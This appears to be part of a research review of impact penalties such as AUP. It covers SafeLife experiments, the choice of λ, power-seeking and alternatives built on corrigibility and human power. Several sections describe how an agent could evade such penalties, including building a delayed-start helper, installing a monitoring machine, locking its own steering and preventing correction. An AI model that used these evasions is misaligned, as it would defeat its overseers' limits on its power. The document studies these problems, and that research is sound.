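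In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They scored side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The score measures how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

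SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent can't learn to pursue a goal that assigns each state its own random number. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress the agent's observations into a single number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward, without choosing it to mean anything in particular. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize it, then 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty. One comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and another had a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

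| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's | Naive penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | About three quarters | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, no spawners, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
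| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, and on two of them the agent also earned more reward than it did without a penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, but they don't know why. On the third task the penalty slowed the agent, which took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 without the penalty.

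The naive penalty did well on side effects in levels without spawners. Those levels don't change by themselves, so counting changed cells comes close to the side-effect score. The penalty also discouraged the agent from moving crates that it could have moved back, which lowered its reward. Still, on two of these tasks, the naive penalty would have been the better choice for designers who had a static environment and cared mainly about damage.

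The 27.8% figure warrants some caution because it comes from the one task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. When they ran that task again on other random levels with the same settings, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalized agent and earned 98% as much reward. They also tested most agents on the same levels used for training. With more levels, AUP caused more side effects, although even its worst configuration caused fewer than the unpenalized agent.

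Adding auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds but did not help here. Agents with four or eight did poorly, and Turner and colleagues had no explanation. They also tried an auxiliary reward made from a fixed random weighting of what the agent sees. It cut side effects by 48% on the task with spawners but did little to reduce them on the other three, so the choice of random goal matters.

The SafeLife results are only about side effects. SafeLife has no off switch, and the version of AUP used there, which ran without rollouts, had failed the off-switch test.

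### Choosing λ

In the AUP gridworlds, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, or 1 − λ after the penalty. If λ is above 1, that net reward is negative, while waiting carries no penalty, so the agent never finishes the task. The upper limit on λ equals the goal's reward, so if the reward were 10, the limit would be 10.

SafeLife agents also stopped acting when the penalty was too strong. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early chooses the no-op before it has learned the task. (These values aren't comparable with the gridworld ones, because the SafeLife penalty isn't divided by the scale.) With a final λ of 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Wainwright and Eckersley's own simple penalty worked best at a λ of 1 and also led to inaction above that.

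Theory offers some guidance. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, suppose that the designers will tell the agent the true reward function at some unknown time, with probability $p$ at each step. Until then, the best agent adds to its primary reward its average attainable utility over the possible true rewards, with weight

$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

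If the designers expect to correct the agent after about ten steps, $p$ is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. If they expect to correct it after two, the weight is 1. This gives λ a meaning, but designers can't use the result directly in AUP. The derivation assumes that the correction will happen whatever the agent does, and it rewards the agent for gaining attainable utility. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might then prevent the correction.

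Designers find λ by trial. The original AUP paper suggests starting high and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, and the future-task experiments used the highest λ at which the agent could still do its task. Lindner and colleagues object that lowering λ step by step may take the agent straight from doing nothing to causing harm.

Suppose a robot has a careful plan with a reward of 0.9 and an impact of 1, and a reckless plan with a reward of 2.5 and an impact of 3. When λ is 1, both plans have negative value, so the robot does nothing. When λ is 0.75, the careful plan is worth 0.15 and the reckless one 0.25, so it chooses the reckless one. It chooses the careful plan only when λ is between 0.8 and 0.9. Krakovna's searches, which went from 1 directly to 0.3, would have missed that range. Smaller steps would find it, but designers don't know in advance how small the steps must be, and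 they learn that they have lowered λ too far when the robot does damage, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so with a deployed robot.

Sometimes no value of λ works because the deviation measure itself is flawed. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, the agent might be penalized for the total mass of its waste. It may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. With a high λ, the plant shuts down, and with a lower one, the agent releases the toxic waste.

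### Chaotic environments

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the world a great deal, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't think it should count as high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election.

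Much of the world is chaotic, including the weather. The usual baselines compare the actual world with one alternative, and in a chaotic environment the two soon differ almost everywhere, whatever the agent does. Lindner and colleagues point out that every action then looks like a large impact, so the agent does nothing. If designers lower λ until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer distinguish a slightly different week of weather from a hurricane. The problem is worse for more capable agents because they can predict more of the differences their actions will make.

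Armstrong and Levinstein designed their penalty to avoid this by comparing probabilities. Before breakfast, Alice's chance of winning is about the same whatever the voter eats, so the penalty for the apricots is close to zero. A plan to rig the count would change her chance a lot. Lindner and colleagues also favour this approach, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete impact measure that used it.

The SafeLife levels with spawners give some evidence on the problem. In those levels, Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty for changed cells outweighed the task reward, and their agents preferred destroying the spawners to letting new cells appear. AUP did far better, probably because stray yellow cells change the board much more than they change what the agent can achieve. This result is encouraging, but AUP ran without rollouts. It therefore never compared two futures far enough ahead for small differences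 to grow, as it would have to in the off-switch test, which requires rollouts.

### Work since then

Later researchers have reused parts of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with imagined value functions, but penalizes only negative changes, the choice that failed the off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents and adjusts λ based on observed outcomes.

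*RLVP* (2026) reports a failure similar to that of the frozen gridworld agents, although its penalty is for breaking rules and is not an impact measure. When the researchers trained with the penalty alone and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run. They call this the "inaction trap".

Side effects remain common. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", such as finishing the requested job but also deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to eleven language models of the GPT-5.4 generation. The models did something the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, as when two emails matched the user's description and the model forwarded one without asking. On unambiguous tasks, the models took unauthorized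 actions in 4.1% of successful runs.

To score these runs, the researchers had to write out which changes each task permitted. Impact measures were meant to make such lists unnecessary, but it is unclear whether AUP could replace this one. AUP might well penalize cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one, because that removes options. But forwarding the wrong email leaves the agent able to do nearly everything it could do before, so AUP might barely penalize it.

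## Would the penalty stop a capable agent from gaining power?

The case for using AUP on a highly capable agent starts from the catastrophic convergence conjecture, that unaligned goals lead to catastrophe because power helps an agent reach them. If that is right, an agent that loses reward whenever it gains power has no motive for the dangerous plans, whatever its goal is. In Turner's 2020 example, a paperclip-making agent with such a penalty wouldn't copy itself or build a chain of factories, but it could still make its existing production a little more efficient.

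The penalty is attractive partly because the agent only has to measure its own abilities, so designers don't have to work out which distant effects count. If the agent scrambled stars that nobody can ever reach, the world would change enormously, but the agent's options would stay about the same, so the penalty would be almost zero.

Turner thought that even one simple auxiliary reward, which gives the agent 1 for every step it is switched on, might be enough. Gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world would all make the agent more likely to stay on. If the penalty also compared what happens after, say, a week of waiting, it seemed to cover all the classic catastrophe scenarios.

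### What the auxiliary goals can miss

An agent gains power to serve its own goal, while the penalty tracks its ability to serve other goals. These two abilities usually rise together. But a capable agent searches for plans that earn a lot of reward at a low penalty, and the best of these may increase its ability to serve its own goal without increasing its ability to serve other goals.

In Turner's example, an agent builds a machine that monitors the agent's behaviour. If the agent ever starts pursuing the survival reward, the machine intervenes and limits it to what it could have achieved on that reward before. The agent's attainable utility for survival therefore never changes. The machine does not intervene while the agent pursues its real goal, so the agent can gain as much power as it likes without penalty. Random auxiliary rewards have the same weakness, because the machine could monitor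 for those too.

### Penalizing the agent's ability to reach its own goal

Turner's answer was to drop the auxiliary goals and use the primary reward $R$ in their place. An agent can't get better at pursuing $R$ while its attainable utility for $R$ stays put. After several revisions, the penalty became

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)]\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

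where $s_a$ is the state after the agent's action and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after a no-op.

The numerator leaves out immediate reward, so the agent can earn reward freely if its future prospects don't improve. This is safe only if collecting reward one step at a time is safe. The numerator also ignores drops in the agent's prospects, because cautious plans often cause them. The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting for one step. It replaces the original scale, which grows as the agent becomes more capable and so weakens the penalty when it matters most. Turner suspected that an agent could get from 50% to 90% of its maximum by being useful, but that getting from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power from people.

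Suppose a robot is three steps from a button that gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Its first step raises its discounted future reward from 0.81 to 0.9, a gain of 0.09. Waiting would have reduced it by 0.081. The penalty is λ times the ratio of these two changes, or 1.11λ. The second step has the same penalty, and pressing the button has none. The ratio is always $1/\gamma$ for a step that is optimal for $R$, when neither that step nor waiting gives any immediate reward. The first step of a takeover would also have a penalty of 1.11λ.

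If a takeover is available and would earn the most reward, modest work barely changes the most reward the agent could get, so it incurs almost no penalty, and only steps towards the takeover incur a large one. But if the only thing to do is walk to the button, the robot incurs the full penalty for walking.

Krakovna suspected that such an agent would either do nothing or simply optimize its reward, depending on λ. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the underlying idea made sense, and asked what it would mean to work towards curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours or find a better source of steel. Turner agreed that these were good questions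 but did not answer them.

The revised penalty also no longer protects against side effects, since a robot whose only goal is to press a button can press it just as well after breaking a vase. Turner accepted this for superintelligent systems, arguing that a smart enough system would avoid breaking vases anyway while people still had power over it. Krakovna's counterexample was an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. If one escaped and killed most of humanity, the AI might be no better at designing viruses than before. The penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks but not to causing the pandemic. This seems to me a serious gap in both the conjecture and the formula, because some of the worst outcomes don't require anyone to take over.

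Turner reported one test, on the off-switch board. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas the model-free version of AUP had disabled it at any λ up to 1. It remained an open question whether the formula leads to useful, moderate behaviour in a richer world.

### The helper

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 low-impact proposal, found a more general way around these penalties. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, which represent great power. The designers choose an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting, so the robot is penalized whenever it moves closer to a teleporter or further from one. With a high λ, it zigzags down the corridor to stay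 two moves from the nearest teleporter at all times.

So far the penalty works. But suppose the robot builds a helper out of spare parts nearby. While it builds, it stays two moves from a teleporter, and its attainable utility for the red button doesn't change. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing, which is never penalized under the stepwise baseline. The helper walks into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The robot gets its reward, and something with the robot's goal now has the power the designers wanted to prevent.

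Switching the helper on could change what the robot can achieve. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong's longer account, solves this with a two-line program that makes the helper do nothing for its first two turns and then do whatever the robot wanted. The penalty looks one step ahead and assumes that the robot would then head for the red button itself, and an idle helper doesn't affect the robot's ability to reach it.

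Inaction rollouts and the inaction baseline restrict the helper only partly. In Armstrong's second layout, the robot starts eight steps from the red button and is penalized for getting any closer. The route that keeps this distance takes 28 turns, while a helper can take a short corridor past the button in nine. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the reward is worth about 0.05 by the long route and 0.39 by the short one, before counting the time to build the helper. The helper can pass right beside the button without a penalty because the robot itself is still eight steps away. Pressing the button would bring a penalty, since the robot could then collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The penalty was meant to keep the robot from becoming able to press the button, but here it only discourages the press itself, which is a much weaker restriction.

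The trick requires the robot to give up some control over the helper. If the helper obeyed a shouted order to press the red button, the robot's own attainable utility would rise as the helper approached the button. Counting the helper's abilities as well would prevent the trick, but that requires defining what a helper is. Armstrong points out that the robot might get the same result by pushing a boulder, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it chose to act differently.

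Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade. If the robot has to give its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button, and it is penalized for that unless the helper will obey it. Armstrong therefore thinks the objection is a bigger problem for AUP, which is meant to limit power, than for relative reachability, which is meant to preserve options.

The underlying problem arises even without a helper. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own later actions. For example, a robot that locks its steering can walk straight past the red button without raising the penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button.

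Turner replied under Armstrong's first post that this was the main open challenge for impact measures, but he expected better design to solve it. The revised penalty was partly meant to do this. When the penalty tracks the agent's own goal, building a helper that will pursue that goal should be penalized, because the helper makes the agent more likely to achieve it.

Armstrong also described a way around this, which Ofer, another forum participant, had pointed out first. Suppose the helper will be ready in $N$ turns if the agent keeps working, or in $N+1$ if it pauses once. The agent programs the helper to waste one turn if it is finished on time and to start immediately if it is finished late. The helper then starts pursuing $R$ at the same moment either way, so working and pausing are worth the same and the agent incurs no penalty for working. Once the helper exists, the agent can stay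 idle forever.

Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether a different design would remove the incentive. Turner's remaining argument was that people had often declared AUP doomed over problems that turned out to be fixable. That is some reason for hope, but each fix so far has left a capable agent with another version of the same trick. The gridworld results don't help either, because their agents couldn't build anything.

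### Which changes are bad?

Even a measure that agents couldn't trick might treat good and bad changes alike. In the chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues, a penalty on the mass of waste favours a little poison over a lot of oxygen. The agent is minimizing exactly what the designers told it to minimize, not evading the penalty.

Unlike a penalty on mass, AUP can distinguish poison from oxygen, because designers can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what they care about. One such reward might be for supplying clean drinking water from the river below the plant. Poison would ruin the agent's ability to earn that reward, but oxygen would not. Lindner and colleagues reply that the auxiliary rewards must then capture people's values well enough across every state the agent might reach. If nobody thinks of the river, the penalty won't protect it, so designers must again list the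 bad effects they want to prevent.

Designers needn't write the whole list by hand. Lindner and colleagues discuss earlier work that infers what people care about from how they have already arranged their surroundings, and work in which the agent asks an overseer which features it may change. They also suggest that the agent should ask for feedback when the penalty is high. I find this more promising than a fixed deduction, since a person could tell the oxygen from the poison if the agent reports them honestly.

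Specifying human values matters less if the only aim is to prevent a takeover, because an agent can gain dangerous power over a river whether or not anyone has told it why people value the river.

### Acting before the true goal is known

In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues derived their guidance on λ from a broader model of an agent that learns its true objective only later. They compared this agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where several likely customers would be easy to reach.

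Their theorem divides the value of a policy into two parts. One is the reward the agent expects to receive before it learns the objective, averaged over the objectives it considers plausible. The other is its power when it learns the objective, discounted for the delay.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP against this standard on two of the earlier gridworlds, telling the agent its true objective after ten steps. Across 1,000 random objectives, AUP did better than an unpenalized agent on 78% on the crate board, but on only 49% on the board with the pacing person. They could not explain the difference. On the designers' intended objective, AUP was ahead by 472 and 495 points on the two boards. On the opposite objective, it was behind by only 2 and 20 points, so it had kept the ability to pursue either one.

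However, the theorem implies that if the average reward is the same in every state, the best agent maximizes its own power until someone tells it what to do. The paper doesn't derive AUP as the solution to this problem, and it couldn't easily do so, because AUP penalizes gains in power that are optimal under the theorem. A designer who wants an agent to avoid both side effects and gaining power therefore needs a separate argument that AUP achieves the second aim.

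### From formulas to trained systems

The penalty also works only if someone can calculate it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that impact measures depend on observing the state of the environment, which is impractical for advanced agents in open-ended settings. Osogami proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. If experience shows that every sequence of up to 99 actions carries very low risk, regulators might allow 100.

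The objection is strongest for a regulator, who has to check the number from outside. An agent can estimate its own attainable utilities from what it observes, as the SafeLife agent did with a neural network, but the penalty is then only as accurate as those estimates.

The penalty also might not become part of a trained agent's objective. It was part of the objective for the gridworld agents that passed the off-switch test, because they planned directly with the penalized reward. Training a neural network on the same reward instead reinforces whatever produced good behaviour during training, which may not include an aversion to power. For example, a network might learn to leave switches alone on the training boards but still try to keep itself running somewhere else.

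Turner and colleagues say in an appendix that knowing which motives an agent should have doesn't tell us how to train an agent to have them. They call this training problem the top technical challenge in AI alignment. Turner concedes at the start of his thesis that nobody knows how to make a very intelligent agent serve human interests. He asks whether designers can still build capable agents that have limited impact and don't seek power of their own accord.

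### Ranking the penalty above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps AUP but relies on it less. It gives a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down, five utilities in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. AUP provides the low-impact utility.

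The agent may not know the true state, so Nayebi defines the penalty over its beliefs. In the version for a single round of decisions, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\bar{u}_i(b)-\bar{u}_i(b')\big|,$$

where $b$ is the agent's belief before it acts, $b'$ is its belief after it has acted and seen the person's reply, and $\bar{u}_i(b)$ is the value, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects for auxiliary utility $i$ when its belief is $b$. This answers part of Osogami's objection, but it has a cost. Suppose the agent gives even odds that a vase is whole, and the person's reply convinces it that the vase is fine. The expected utility of a whole vase rises from 0.5 to 1, and the formula counts an impact of 0.5 although nothing has happened to the vase.

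This version also scores states directly rather than by how well the agent could pursue a goal from them. It therefore measures attainable utility only if designers build that into the auxiliary utilities, as they do with one that depends on whether the off switch still works.

Nayebi weights higher-priority terms so heavily that no gain on the task can justify violating them. If task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact that matters is 0.01, the impact term needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. A λ that large would have made the agents in the AUP gridworlds do nothing. Nayebi's agent can instead wait for a person's approval, and according to the single-round theorem, it always will.

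A later theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, so it is relevant to Armstrong's objection. It bounds the chance of a safety violation if the agent has learned all five utilities accurately and plans almost optimally. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever become unsafe, though it is possible to check a limited number of steps.

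This does less for AUP than it may seem, because most of the protection against resisting shutdown comes from the two utilities at the top of the ranking. The guarantee also relies on accurately learned utilities, so the training problem remains unsolved. Nayebi regards that as an ordinary machine-learning problem of data and evaluation, but Turner's appendix suggests it is the hard part.

### Protecting human power instead

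Limiting the agent's power protects people only indirectly. Shah asked why restraining an agent's pursuit of its own goal should keep humans able to pursue theirs. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead makes human power the agent's objective, so that the agent doesn't have to guess what anyone wants.

Drawing on both relative reachability and AUP, they consider a wide range of goals that a person might have, where each goal is to bring about some event. The person's power, measured in bits, is

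$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta},$$

where $V(g)$ is the probability that the person achieves goal $g$ if they try. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 favours reliable choices. With $\zeta$ at 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has none.

The agent has to combine power across people, and how it does so matters a great deal. Suppose an assistant's user and a bystander can each choose among four certain outcomes, which gives them 2 bits of power each. The assistant could raise the user to 64 options by leaving the bystander with only one. It would do so if it maximized only the user's power, which would rise from 2 bits to 6. It would also do so if it maximized the total, because the total would rise from 4 bits to 6 even though it includes the bystander's power.

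Heitzig and Potham avoid this by making losses count for more when a person has little power left. In one version of their formula, the agent divides one by each person's number of options, adds the results, and tries to keep the total low. The total is 0.5 at the start and about 1.02 after the change. It could not fall below 1 however many options the first person gained, so the agent would leave the second person alone.

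They also have the agent assume that people prepare for the worst thing it hasn't ruled out doing. This gives the agent a reason to make commitments, such as promising to respond to certain commands, because people can do more when they know how it will behave. The agent also maximizes only softly, choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one, in case the measure is wrong.

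The approach needs a good model of the world and of how people make decisions, which AUP was designed to do without. It also brings back part of the original problem. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to follow orders and accept correction, but also to protect itself from harm and disempowerment. An agent that is useful to people has a reason to stay switched on, so whether it accepts shutdown depends on how much power it calculates people would have without it.
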